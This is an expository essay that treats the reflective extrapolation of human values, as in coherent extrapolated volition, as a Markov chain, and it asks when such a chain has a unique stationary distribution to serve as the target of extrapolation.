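# Value reflection as a random process: stationary distributions as targets for extrapolation

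## Why the end of reflection might be a distribution

People change what they value as they learn, argue and grow older. Extrapolating someone's values means working out what they would want if they knew more, had thought more or had grown more. Some philosophers hold that these extrapolated wants determine what is good for a person, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed them as the goal for a very powerful AI system. On the usual picture, a person's values stop changing if they reflect for long enough.

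Where a person's reflection ends up may depend on chance, since the argument they happen to hear first or the book they happen to find could change which values they come to hold. One way to handle this is to treat reflection as a random process and assign a probability to each set of values the person might hold. The mathematical theory of such processes is well developed, and it shows that under certain conditions these probabilities converge in the long run, even if the person's values keep changing. No canonical text fully applies this theory to extrapolated values, but parts of the application exist, including one in the essay that gave extrapolation its best-known form.

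### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He gives several accounts of what is wrong with handing over A: Fred would be disappointed, he would look back and wish he had chosen differently, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. All the accounts agree in this case, so people skip the extrapolation and say that Fred wants box B.

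If Fred were instead a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, and we asked him what code a benevolent AI should run, he would need years of education, answers to moral questions he cannot yet frame, and perhaps a better brain. Yudkowsky remarks that different "Everett branches" of Fred (copies of him in the diverging worlds described by one interpretation of quantum mechanics) would probably write different AIs. Years of growth could therefore lead Fred to many different programs, whereas the one fact he was missing in the earlier example led him to a single box.

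Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, extends this from Fred to humanity. An AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The first condition applies to the example of the boxes. Thinking faster would help a Fred who builds a contraption of ropes and sticks to reach a banana but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky's example for the third condition is a Fred who wants to kill a man named Steve out of hatred, but who believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at the wish if his hatred faded. The last condition is included because people form their values in company, so a model of Fred reflecting alone in a padded cell would get him wrong.

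"Coherent" limits the AI to acting on wishes that people would largely share once extrapolated. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives the standard example. Nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want no AI to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

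The main reason to target the end of reflection, rather than write down good principles for an AI to follow, is that the principles would contain mistakes. In Arbital's example, if the ancient Greeks had programmed such a machine, they would have told it to promote glorious death in battle, and they would have needed some way for it to find and correct the error. Yudkowsky makes the same point by noting that many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by America in 2000. Another reason is political, since people who disagree about what is right might still agree on a procedure for finding out, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to run the experiment.

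The worry about mistakes supports an open-ended procedure but has no bearing on whether that procedure has a single result. The electron comparison depends on there being a single result. An electron has a mass regardless of what physicists do next, but whether a reflecting person has an endpoint in a similar sense is an open question.

### Endpoints under a fixed rule

A value state is a description of what someone values at one moment, detailed enough for the purpose at hand. A reflection step is one unit of reflection, such as hearing an argument or revising a principle. Reflection is deterministic if the present value state completely determines the next one.

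Taking the cube root is one such rule. If you enter 8 on a calculator and press the cube-root key repeatedly, the display goes to 2, then 1.26, then 1.08, and approaches 1. If you start from −8, it approaches −1, and if you start from 0, it stays at 0. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so −1, 0 and 1 are all fixed points. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby starting points move towards. Here 1 and −1 are attractors but 0 is not, because a number a millionth above zero ends up near 1 and a number a millionth below it ends up near −1. The rule involves no chance, but someone who knew only that the starting number was close to zero could do no better than give odds on the two endpoints.

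Many accounts of reflection have it end at a fixed point. In reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, a person adjusts particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit and further adjustment would change nothing. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that repeatedly predicts what an idealized humanity would want and determines which desires converge. Its companion page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory states the idea most firmly, identifying what is right, for a given person at a given moment, with a logical constant. The person is uncertain about it roughly as one is uncertain about the billionth digit of pi. On that view, any probabilities measure the person's ignorance of a single answer.

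Yudkowsky was less committed in 2004. He wrote that different satisfactory initial definitions of volition might fall into different self-consistent attractors, or might all converge to essentially the same endpoint. An initial definition is the programmers' first way of extrapolating people. The extrapolated people then choose a better way, and so on until the choice endorses itself. If there were several endpoints, each best by its own standard, he would accept any that was good to live in. He added that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might have a huge effect on which one humanity got, and joked about rolling thirteen dice to choose the program's random seeds.

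An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. *It’s a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* quotes a passage that uses this term from the constitution the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The passage provides for the case in which no "privileged basin of consensus" exists.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Several attractors form a distribution only if each has a probability. Yudkowsky introduces these probabilities through what he calls spread, one of three measures he describes as ad hoc.

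Spread covers cases where what a person would come to want is unpredictable, intractable or random. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one. In the third case, you can predict only the probability. Yudkowsky writes that the outcome may depend on quantum events, on facts that are settled but unknown, or on a calculation too long for anyone to carry out.

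He puts all three under one word, which is reasonable for someone who has to act on the forecast, but they support different conclusions. If the 30% comes from an unknown fact, such as whether you will skip breakfast, then learning that fact moves it close to 0% or 100%. A faster computer does the same for an intractable calculation. In both cases there was only one answer, and the distribution described the forecaster's uncertainty. Only the quantum source gives a distribution that no further information would remove, so it seems right to say that the person's volition itself is spread out only in that case. Nobody knows how much of the randomness in human reflection is of this kind.

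In the answers to questions at the end of the essay, Yudkowsky says that no one could simulate people perfectly, whatever the computing power, because of quantum divergences. The AI would extrapolate "a spread-out range of possibilities, not the answer", and a definite answer may not exist even in principle. He imagines an approximate forecast with 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing on some proposition. The 78% to 82% is a share of people, and the 99% is a probability about that share. A distribution over the values one person might reach gives probabilities, which are easy to confuse with shares of people.

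Yudkowsky thinks more reflection can either narrow or widen the spread. You may be torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, yet predictably move to Australia if you became a nicer person. But if you are undecided about what kind of person to become, that can make millions of later choices uncertain too.

Muddle, his second measure, is self-contradiction. For example, you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but you would complain that you wanted one if you didn't. Suppose someone treats this as a rule and keeps granting your wish. You stop wanting the banana once you have it and want it again once you lose it, so your wants alternate forever. The rule is deterministic but has no fixed point. You want a banana half the time, but so might someone whose wants followed a coin toss, so probabilities alone do not distinguish conflict from chance.

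They also leave out distance, which measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, it would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's example is a far-future humanity with an 80% probability of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason that anyone alive could understand. At that distance, even an 80% probability is a weaker result than it looks, and his rules for acting under spread also take distance into account.

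So the proposal has allowed for a distribution from the start, but Yudkowsky did not supply a model of where the probabilities come from. Spread describes a forecast, but it doesn't cover how one change of mind leads to the next or whether the probabilities ever stop changing.

### Carlsmith on choosing a procedure

Spread arises within a single way of extrapolating someone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the further difficulty that there are many ways to extrapolate someone, and perhaps no fact makes one of them correct. He is criticizing idealizing subjectivism, a view he has himself been drawn to, which holds that something is valuable for you because an idealized version of you would value it.

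He starts with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot reserved for its goal. Anyone can make Clippy better informed and then check the slot to see whether its values have survived. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that the idealization is supposed to turn into definite values. Whatever comes out counts as what the person values, so nobody can test the procedure against an answer they already have, as they could when checking whether someone tells the time correctly.

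Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn them into an egoist. Should the ideal procedure include reading it? They would probably see the novel as brainwashing before reading it and as insight afterwards. Order may matter too, since two versions of a person might take in all the same facts, books and experiences in different sequences and end up with very different values.

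Carlsmith considers three ways to single out a procedure and objects to each. The first is to require full information, but facts do not determine how much weight a simple principle should get against a strong intuition. The second is to ask which procedure the person favours now, but people are torn about that too, and their answer might vary with the weather or what they had for breakfast. The third is to ask which procedure they would favour once idealized. This is circular, and it is also too easy to satisfy, because a process that brainwashed them into loving paperclips could leave them convinced that it was the right one.

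Much of this would matter less if all reasonable procedures gave about the same result, and Carlsmith allows that they might. In the discussion under *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant lists reasons to expect this, including that human brains are very similar, people have already converged a good deal on morality, and negotiation can build compromises between rival values. The online essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* concedes that humans might diverge radically as they reflect, but still guesses that the vast majority, including dictators, would want a world of flourishing beings. Several commenters reply that some people enjoy cruelty and might go on endorsing it. These views rest mostly on people's impressions of other people, not on measurement, and the past convergence on morality happened under shared conditions that a long private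 reflection might not reproduce.

Partial agreement seems more likely. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote the universe to helium or to eating bricks, even if they differed widely on subtler matters. The distribution would then put almost no probability on some states and spread the rest widely over the others.

A distribution addresses part of Carlsmith's argument. If the order in which a person encounters books and arguments affects their final values, one can assign probabilities to the orders and calculate the resulting probabilities over values. This helps much less with choosing between reflection procedures, because mixing their results requires a weight for each, and choosing the weights raises the same question again. Carlsmith makes a similar point about averaging idealized selves, drawing one at random, or having them vote. Anyone who uses a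 probability model of reflection therefore has to assume some procedure and defend it on other grounds.

### The two targets in exact form

Let *S* be the set of value states under consideration and let *f* be a deterministic rule that takes each state to the next. A fixed-point target gives one state for each starting point. Applying *f* repeatedly to a person's present state *s* leads towards a state *s\** with *f*(*s\**) = *s\**, and *s\** is what the person should get.

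Anyone who calls this precise needs to specify what counts as a state, the rule *f*, and the starting state, and give a reason to think that the sequence from that start settles. The starting state can matter a great deal, as in the calculator example near zero, and the sequence may not settle, as in the case of the muddled banana-wanter.

A distributional target gives every state *x* in *S* a probability *p*(*x*), and the probabilities add up to 1. The fixed-point target is the special case in which a single state has probability 1. A distribution can be spread over many states and still be precise, just as a 30% chance of wanting a banana is an exact statement about an uncertain outcome. The proponent still has to say what the states are. They must also replace *f* with the probability of each possible next state, and say whether those probabilities reflect chance in the world or a forecaster's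 ignorance. Finally, they must say whether the target is the distribution after a set number of steps or in the long run, and whether it depends on where the person started.

The same distribution can describe two different outcomes of reflection. Suppose there are a hundred extrapolated Freds and a 30% chance of wanting bananas. Perhaps thirty of them come to want bananas permanently and the other seventy never want one again. In that case each Fred's reflection has ended, with the result determined by chance. Or perhaps all hundred keep changing their minds indefinitely, and on any late enough day about thirty happen to want one. Then no Fred's reflection ever ends, and only the proportions are stable. To tell these cases apart, we need the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state.

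## Building a Markov model of changing values

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A modeller must choose the states, the length of a step and the probabilities before applying the mathematics, and most of the philosophical assumptions are in those choices.

### States, steps and probabilities

Suppose someone is thinking about what to do when the welfare of many people conflicts with the rights of a few. In state W they put welfare first, in state R they put rights first, and in state U they are undecided. At each step they hear one argument on the subject. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

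| Present state | Next state W | Next state R | Next state U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| R | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| U | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

This table is the transition matrix, written *P*. Each row adds up to 1 because the person must end up in one of the states, even if it is the one they started in. It takes ten arguments on average to unsettle someone in W and twenty to unsettle someone in R.

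The list of states is not neutral. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that the way people divide up possibilities already expresses some of their values. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans lunch by asking which of the two to have, and she may end up eating something different than if she had asked whether she wanted spicy food. Aronowitz is writing about the categories a person thinks in, but a modeller's categories raise a similar problem. Someone who came to care less about both welfare and rights, and more about beauty, would not fit properly in the table. The chain also can't reach a value state that nobody listed. This limits its use for extrapolation, because growth might lead people to values they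 can't yet describe.

The zeros in the table also depend on how many arguments the modeller counts as one step. With one argument per step, nobody goes straight from W to R. If a step were two arguments, someone in W would have a 3% chance of being in R after one step, because they could become undecided at the first argument (0.10) and move to R at the second (0.30).

Someone who starts out undecided has probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 for W, R and U after one argument. After two, the probability of W is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.39, and the same calculation gives 0.405 for R and 0.205 for U. Seabrook and Wiskott (2022) point out in *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* that although any single path through the states is random, the starting distribution determines every later one. The chain therefore follows a deterministic rule, but the rule acts on distributions,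 not on value states. A stationary distribution is a fixed point of that rule, which in this example is 30% W, 60% R and 10% U.

### Deterministic rules as a special case

A deterministic rule for value states is a transition matrix with only zeros and ones. The banana-wanter whose wants alternate forever has a two-state matrix where each state leads to the other with probability 1.

A deterministic model in which people always make their likeliest move can be a poor approximation to a random one. In the example, the likeliest move from each state is to stay there (with probability 0.90 for W, 0.95 for R and 0.40 for U), so the deterministic model has three fixed points and nobody ever changes their mind. In the original chain, however, an undecided person has a 60% chance of making up their mind at each step, and only about a 1% chance of staying undecided through five arguments in a row.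 Always predicting the likeliest next move gets the long run completely wrong, even though no other method of prediction is right more often at each step.

There is a better way to connect the two kinds of model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014), a mathematical study of simulations in which many agents interact, uses the fact that any Markov chain is equivalent to a series of deterministic rules drawn at random. Five rules are enough for the example, and we can think of each as a kind of argument:

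| Kind of argument | Probability | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong case for welfare | 0.05 | moves U to W, and R to U |
| Weak case for welfare | 0.25 | moves U to W |
| Strong case for rights | 0.10 | moves W to U, and U to R |
| Weak case for rights | 0.20 | moves U to R |
| Unconvincing argument | 0.40 | changes nothing |

These rules reproduce the matrix exactly. For example, the two cases for welfare together give an undecided person a 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 chance of moving to W. Under these rules, each argument has a fixed effect on each value state, and chance only decides which argument the person hears. The matrix would be the same if everyone heard the same arguments and responded to them at random, so we can't tell from the matrix whether the randomness comes from which arguments people hear or from how they respond. The equivalence requires each draw to be independent of the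 earlier ones and the mix of arguments to stay the same.

### When the order of arguments matters

Under the Markov property, once you know the present state, knowing the earlier states doesn't help you predict the next one. The order in which a person hears arguments can still affect where they end up. Suppose an undecided person hears a strong case for rights and then a weak case for welfare. The first argument moves them to R, and the second has no effect on people in R, so they stay there. If they hear the weak case for welfare first, they move to W, and the strong case for rights then unsettles them and moves them to U. In both orders, each argument's effect depends only on the person's state when they hear it. Carlsmith's two readers of the same books could therefore both be following a single Markov chain.

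The property fails if the order has a lasting effect that the present state does not include. Imagine two undecided people, one of whom has just given up W and the other R. If the first remembers what was wrong with W and is unlikely to go back to it, a single row for U can't describe both people.

*Causal Persuasion* (2026) contains a more detailed model in which order has lasting effects. A series of persuaders with conflicting aims talk to one listener, and each can point out new factors and propose a causal story that uses them. A naive listener accepts a causal claim if it is merely possible but drops it only when someone refutes it, so it matters a great deal who speaks first. The listener also remembers every factor they have heard of. Two listeners might therefore accept the same story but know of different factors, so the next persuader would have different factors to use with each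 of them. A value state for such a listener would have to include both the story and the factors they know of.

The general fix is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. Aronowitz describes friends who play a series of tic-tac-toe games and tend to take more risks when they are ahead overall. The board alone is a poor guide to their next move, so an experienced player might treat the board plus the overall score as the state. In the running example, we could split U into three states, for people who were last in W, people who were last in R, and people who have never decided. This gives five states in total, a small increase that is enough if the only part of the past that matters is where people last stood.

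A model with a longer memory needs many more probabilities. If a person's next move depends on their last ten value states, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories, and each needs its own row of probabilities. With twenty there are about 3.5 billion. Language models are an extreme case. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats all the text that a model can take in at once as a single state. A model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for *K* of them then has roughly *T* to the power *K* states. The paper estimates that the matrix for GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. That is far too little text to estimate the entries by counting how often each move occurs.

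Many histories never happen, though, so the model needs fewer rows. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) makes this point about language, where only a small part of the vocabulary can sensibly follow a word such as "cat". In the running example, the ban on direct moves between W and R cuts the number of possible ten-state histories from 59,049 to 8,119. That is still far more than the original three rows, and each further state of memory multiplies the number by about 2.4. Adding memory can therefore restore the Markov property in principle, but it is practical only if reflection depends mainly on recent states or if a short summary of the past is enough.

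### Merging states

We may also want to merge states whose differences don't interest us. The merged process is still a Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution, if the original chain meets a condition called lumpability. The standard version, from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell, requires that for any two groups of merged states, every state in the first group has the same total probability of moving into the second.

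Suppose we want to know only whether someone is decided, so we merge W and R. People in W become undecided with probability 0.10 and people in R with probability 0.05, so the condition fails. Someone who has just made up their mind is equally likely to be in W or R, so their chance of becoming undecided at the next argument is 7.5%. If they stay decided through twenty arguments, they are probably in R, since people in W tend to become undecided sooner, and the chance falls to about 6.3%. In the merged process, unlike the original, how long someone has been decided helps to predict what they will do next. If both probabilities were 0.10, the merger would work. Merging U with either W or R also fails, so this example can't be made smaller without losing the Markov property. Pooling survey answers from people with different transition matrices can break the property in much the same way.

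Merging states is more useful when each state describes a whole group, as it must if people are to grow up together in the way Yudkowsky wanted. In the voter model, a standard simple model of opinion change, a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Eight agents with three possible opinions can be arranged in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways. Tracking only the number of agents who hold each opinion reduces these to 45 states. But *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) reports that in opinion models these totals form a Markov chain only if every agent is equally likely to interact with every other. People mostly talk to their friends and family, so a model that tracks only how many people hold each view will usually omit information that affects what happens next.

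### What constant probabilities assume

So far the matrix has stayed the same at every step, which makes the chain homogeneous. This assumption is separate from the Markov property. It means the thousandth argument has the same 10% chance of unsettling someone in W as the first. That would be wrong if people grow more stubborn with age, if familiar arguments lose their force, or if good arguments run out.

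Studies of moral choice provide some evidence against it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), which draws on research in moral psychology, notes that people's first few choices can be unstable and may not match their later preferences. Many participants also changed their preferences between sessions. These results concern preferences between actions, not deeper values, so someone might change their answers while still thinking equality more important than efficiency. Answers are also noisy. A person who gives a W answer one day and an R answer the next may have changed their mind or made a mistake, or their tendency to change may itself be shifting as they get used to the questions.

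If the transition probabilities change only during the first few steps, this matters little, because the modeller can start the chain once they have settled. If they keep changing, the modeller could add the number of arguments heard so far to the state, which formally makes the probabilities constant again. But then the person never returns to the same state, so the modeller would have to merge states again before asking how often the person is in each one over the long run.

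The circumstances of reflection also affect the probabilities. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a language model on ambiguous moral dilemmas and found that reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs. Further training on moral argument cut this to 6.6%, although the model then accepted the user's framing 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%. If people respond similarly, a modeller could treat the order of presentation as part of the randomness in each step, provided the order is random. If one side always speaks first, the matrix describes reflection under that arrangement and may not apply to any other.

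### Chance in the world and ignorance of the details

Like Yudkowsky's spread, the 0.10 in the first row could represent real chance or ignorance of settled facts. If it represents ignorance, it is the share of people in W who have whatever further features make them give way.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) examines whether the brain magnifies the thermal and quantum noise in its molecules enough to affect behaviour. Chaotic systems typically magnify tiny differences, and there is good evidence of chaos in single neurons, small networks of neurons and epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about normal activity in the whole brain. If any scale between molecules and behaviour is not chaotic, the noise from below averages out there, and the important uncertainty comes from the person's environment. Chance would then affect which of the five kinds of argument the person hears, but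 not how they respond. AI Impacts thinks chaos is probably present at every scale in at least some part of the brain in some circumstances, but says this is hard to show.

Watching people change their minds would not show whether the underlying process is random or deterministic. The baker's system, an example in Werndl's *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009), moves a point in a square by stretching the square to twice its width and half its height, cutting it in two and putting the right half on top of the left. Every step is deterministic, but an observer who records only whether the point is on the left or the right gets a sequence with exactly the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin. Werndl also shows that any random process has a deterministic counterpart that gives the same observations, though she calls the general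 construction a cheat because its states encode the whole past and future. W, R and U are very coarse descriptions of a person, so a deterministic process underneath could easily produce moves between them that look random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls the result of such coarse description an "epistemic form of nondeterminism", since the underlying equations remain deterministic.

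Even on this second reading, there may be no endpoint, so the distribution need not measure our ignorance of one. The logistic map is an example. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, then 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and 0.59, and it never settles down. Starting from 0.201, it gives almost the same numbers at first, but after ten steps the two sequences are at about 0.15 and 0.99.

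Although the individual numbers are hard to predict, their long-run distribution is known exactly. Its density is

*q*(*x*) = 1 / (π√(*x*(1 − *x*))),

a result that *Noisy Fixed Points* (2024) credits to the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. The density is lowest in the middle and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. About 20% of the numbers in a long sequence fall below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, but only about 6% fall between 0.45 and 0.55. If you draw *x* from this distribution and apply the rule, the result has the same distribution. Davies and Xiao (2024), in *Spectral theoretic characterisation of Markov chain convergence*, prove that if the starting number is drawn from any probability density at all, its distribution approaches this one as the rule repeats. For reasonably smooth starting densities, the remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as something that halves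 at every step.

The apparent randomness comes from the starting number. If we write *x* as the squared sine of an angle, each step of the rule doubles the angle, which in effect shifts its binary digits one place to the left. Each step therefore uses another digit of the starting point. *On the history of the Ulam's Conjugacy* (2016) recounts that Ulam and von Neumann had suggested the rule as a way to generate random numbers, and that von Neumann saw the drawback that a real computer stores only finitely many digits, so the sequence eventually runs out of them and stays at 0.

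Suppose a person's values followed a chaotic rule of this kind, although the formula is not a model of anyone's values. A forecaster who knew the exact starting state could calculate what the person would value at any step, without using probabilities. The values would still never settle, but the share of time the person spends in each range of values would be stable in the long run. For the logistic map, those shares are the distribution *q*. So a distribution can sensibly describe where reflection leads even if the world is deterministic, and knowing more about the person would not let us replace it with an endpoint.

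But a sequence that starts at 0 stays there, and so does one that starts at 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. *Formal proof of the approximation of a random phenomenon* (2025) notes that such exceptional starting points together have measure zero, so a number picked uniformly at random from the interval has probability zero of being one of them. Still, putting all the probability on either 0 or 0.75 gives another distribution that the rule leaves unchanged. A process can therefore have several stationary distributions, and finding one does not show that reflection will approach it.

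## Checking whether a single long-run distribution exists

A stationary distribution for the running example is easy to find, but it is harder to show that it is the only one and that a reflecting person's probabilities approach it from any starting point.

### Balancing the flows

A distribution is stationary if, at each step, as much probability enters every state as leaves it. In the example, people leave W with probability 0.10 and enter it only from U, with probability 0.30. A stationary distribution must therefore satisfy

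0.10 π(W) = 0.30 π(U),

and the same reasoning for R gives

0.05 π(R) = 0.30 π(U).

So π(W) is three times π(U), and π(R) is six times π(U). The three must add up to 1, so π(W) is 30%, π(R) is 60% and π(U) is 10%, as stated earlier.

Suppose 1,000 people start in these proportions, with 300 in W, 600 in R and 100 in U. At the next argument, about 30 people in W and 30 in R become undecided, while about 60 of the undecided settle, 30 in W and 30 in R, so the totals stay the same. An undecided person is equally likely to go either way, so R has twice as many people as W only because people in R are half as likely to become undecided.

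In this example, the flows balance between each pair of states separately. Seabrook and Wiskott call such a chain reversible because, once it reaches its stationary distribution, it looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. But stationarity only requires each state's total inflow to match its total outflow. Suppose instead that people in W could move only to R (with probability 0.10), people in R only to U (0.05), and people in U only to W (0.30). The stationary distribution is still 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but now everyone cycles through the three states in the same order. Many people would see that as a defect in someone's reasoning, and it can't be detected from the distribution alone.

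### Reaching every state

Every chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution. It has exactly one if it is irreducible, meaning it can get from any state to any other in some number of steps. We can check this by repeatedly multiplying by the transition matrix, which gives the probabilities for two steps, then three, and so on. In the example, the chain is irreducible because the two-step matrix has no zeros. Its smallest entry is the 1.5% chance of going from R to W.

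The test would fail if some views were final. Suppose that nobody ever leaves W or R, so that both states are absorbing, and that undecided people behave as before. Let *h* be the probability that an undecided person ends up in W. They either move there at the next argument or stay undecided and face the same odds again, so

*h* = 0.30 + 0.40*h*,

which gives *h* = 1/2. By symmetry they also have a 1/2 chance of ending up in R, and they take about 1.7 arguments on average to decide.

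The long-run distribution now depends on the starting point. If 70% of people start in W, 10% in R and 20% in U, they end up 80% in W and 20% in R. A group that starts with everyone in R stays there. Any split between W and R with nobody undecided is stationary, so there are infinitely many stationary distributions.

A closed class is a set of states that the chain can move around in freely but never leave. *Markov chains revisited* (Kuntz, 2020) proves that in a finite chain, each closed class has exactly one stationary distribution of its own, and all the chain's other stationary distributions are mixtures of these. If reflection has several closed classes, it preserves some of the disagreements people start with and can turn early luck into permanent differences. We could still calculate a long-run distribution for each starting point, but no single one would apply to everybody.

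Irreducibility is sufficient but not necessary for a unique stationary distribution. Suppose W is absorbing but people can still leave R. Everyone eventually ends up in W, so the only stationary distribution puts all its probability there, and the target is again a fixed point. This is a worrying way to get a unique answer. W gets all the probability because nobody can leave it, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. The same would happen with a dogma that everyone had a one-in-a-million chance of adopting at each step and that nobody ever gave up.

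It may also be impossible to tell from evidence whether a view is final. Suppose people leave W with probability 0.0001 and R with probability 0.00005. The chain is then irreducible, and balancing the flows gives a long-run distribution of about 33.3% in W, 66.7% in R and 0.01% in U, wherever people start. If both probabilities were exactly zero, a group that started undecided would split evenly between W and R, while a group that started in W would stay there. After a hundred arguments, only about 1% of the people who started in W would have left it even once, so the two models would be very hard to tell apart. Whether a single long-run distribution exists can therefore depend on probabilities that are too small to measure.

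### Avoiding a fixed rhythm

A chain can be irreducible and still fail to approach its stationary distribution. For the person who wants a banana every other day, the only stationary distribution gives probability 1/2 to wanting one and 1/2 to not wanting one. But if they want a banana today, the probability that they want one on later days goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and never settles.

The trouble is that this person can return to a state only after an even number of steps. The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps after which the chain can return to it, so here it is 2. A state with period 1 is aperiodic. In the running example, people in any state may still be there after the next argument, so a return after one step is possible and every state is aperiodic. An irreducible chain is aperiodic if an argument might leave someone unmoved in at least one state.

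If reflection cycled with a fixed period, its result would depend on when we stopped it. For example, if each generation in a culture rejected its parents' values and returned to its grandparents', extrapolating for 100 generations would give the opposite answer from extrapolating for 101.

Even a small chance of breaking an exact rhythm makes it fade over time, though. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) describes a day labourer who finds work with probability α when unemployed and loses it with probability β when employed. In the long run the labourer is unemployed with probability β/(α + β), which is 40% if α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. The banana-wanter is the extreme case where both probabilities are 1. If both are 0.99 instead, the distribution approaches half and half, but it takes about 200 steps to get within one percentage point. Real reflection is probably irregular enough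 to pass this test, but a strong tendency to alternate could still last a long time.

### Two theorems about the long run

The convergence theorem covers finite chains that are irreducible and aperiodic. Such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution π, and for any states *x* and *y*,

*P*ⁿ(*x*, *y*) → π(*y*) as *n* → ∞,

where *P*ⁿ(*x*, *y*) is the probability of being in *y* after *n* steps from *x*. A chain that approaches one stationary distribution from every start in this way is called ergodic.

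Kuntz proves convergence by coupling. Suppose one person starts in W and another in R, and they hear independent arguments. Once they meet, meaning they are in the same state at the same time, their futures have the same probabilities. The gap between their two distributions after *n* steps is therefore at most the probability that they have not yet met, which falls to zero in the running example. Two banana-wanters who start on opposite days never meet, and neither do two people who start in different absorbing states.

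By the ergodic theorem, if a finite chain is irreducible, then with probability 1 the share of time a single path spends in state *y* approaches π(*y*), whatever the starting state. This holds even if the chain is periodic, so the banana-wanter does spend half their days wanting a banana. Sargent and Stachurski use "ergodic" for this weaker property, which can cause confusion.

The reason is that each time a person returns to a state, the process starts afresh. The waits between visits are independent and have the same distribution, so their average settles down, and π(*y*) is 1 divided by the average wait. We can check this for U. An undecided person's next argument takes one step, after which there is a 30% chance that they are in W, where they stay for 10 arguments on average, and a 30% chance that they are in R, where they stay for 20. The average wait until they are next undecided is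 therefore

1 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 = 10 steps,

and 1/10 is π(U).

The convergence theorem describes the share of many reflectors who are in a state at a given moment, while the ergodic theorem describes the share of time that one reflector spends there. In the running example, both shares approach 30%, 60% and 10%. But when a group of banana-wanters all start on the same day, the share who want a banana keeps switching between 100% and 0%, even though each of them wants one half the time.

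When W and R are absorbing, the share of time one person spends in a view also differs from the share of people who hold it. Like the Freds who settle permanently, each undecided person eventually spends almost all their time in one view, while a large group of them splits evenly between the two. It matters which share someone choosing a target means, because "half the time" and "half the people" might call for different compromises.

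### Infinitely many value states

A chain with infinitely many states can pass both tests and still have no stationary distribution, because it may not return to its earlier states often enough. A state is recurrent if the chain is sure to return to it, and positive recurrent if the average time to return is also finite. Kuntz shows that a stationary distribution assigns positive probability only to positive recurrent states.

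Suppose we describe a person by the number of moral principles they hold, with no upper limit. Each argument adds one principle with probability *p* and otherwise removes one, or leaves the number at zero if there are none to remove. This is a random walk on the non-negative whole numbers. *Notes for Lectures 16 and 17* (2020), a University of Arizona handout, gives the results for walks of this kind, which have a unique stationary distribution if *p* is below 1/2 and none if *p* is 1/2 or more.

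This is because, in a stationary distribution, the person must move from each number of principles to the next as often as they move back. If *p* is 0.4, each number is therefore two-thirds as likely as the number below it, so the person has no principles a third of the time and one principle two-ninths of the time. If *p* is 1/2, every number would have to be equally likely, but infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. The person is still sure to return to zero, but the average wait is infinite. If they start with no principles, their chance of having none is about 8% after 100 arguments and 0.8% after 10,000. If *p* is above 1/2, the number of principles tends to grow and eventually stays above any given number permanently.

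Reflection like this would not converge, even to a probability distribution over value states, because the probability of finding the person in any finite set of those states would fall towards zero.

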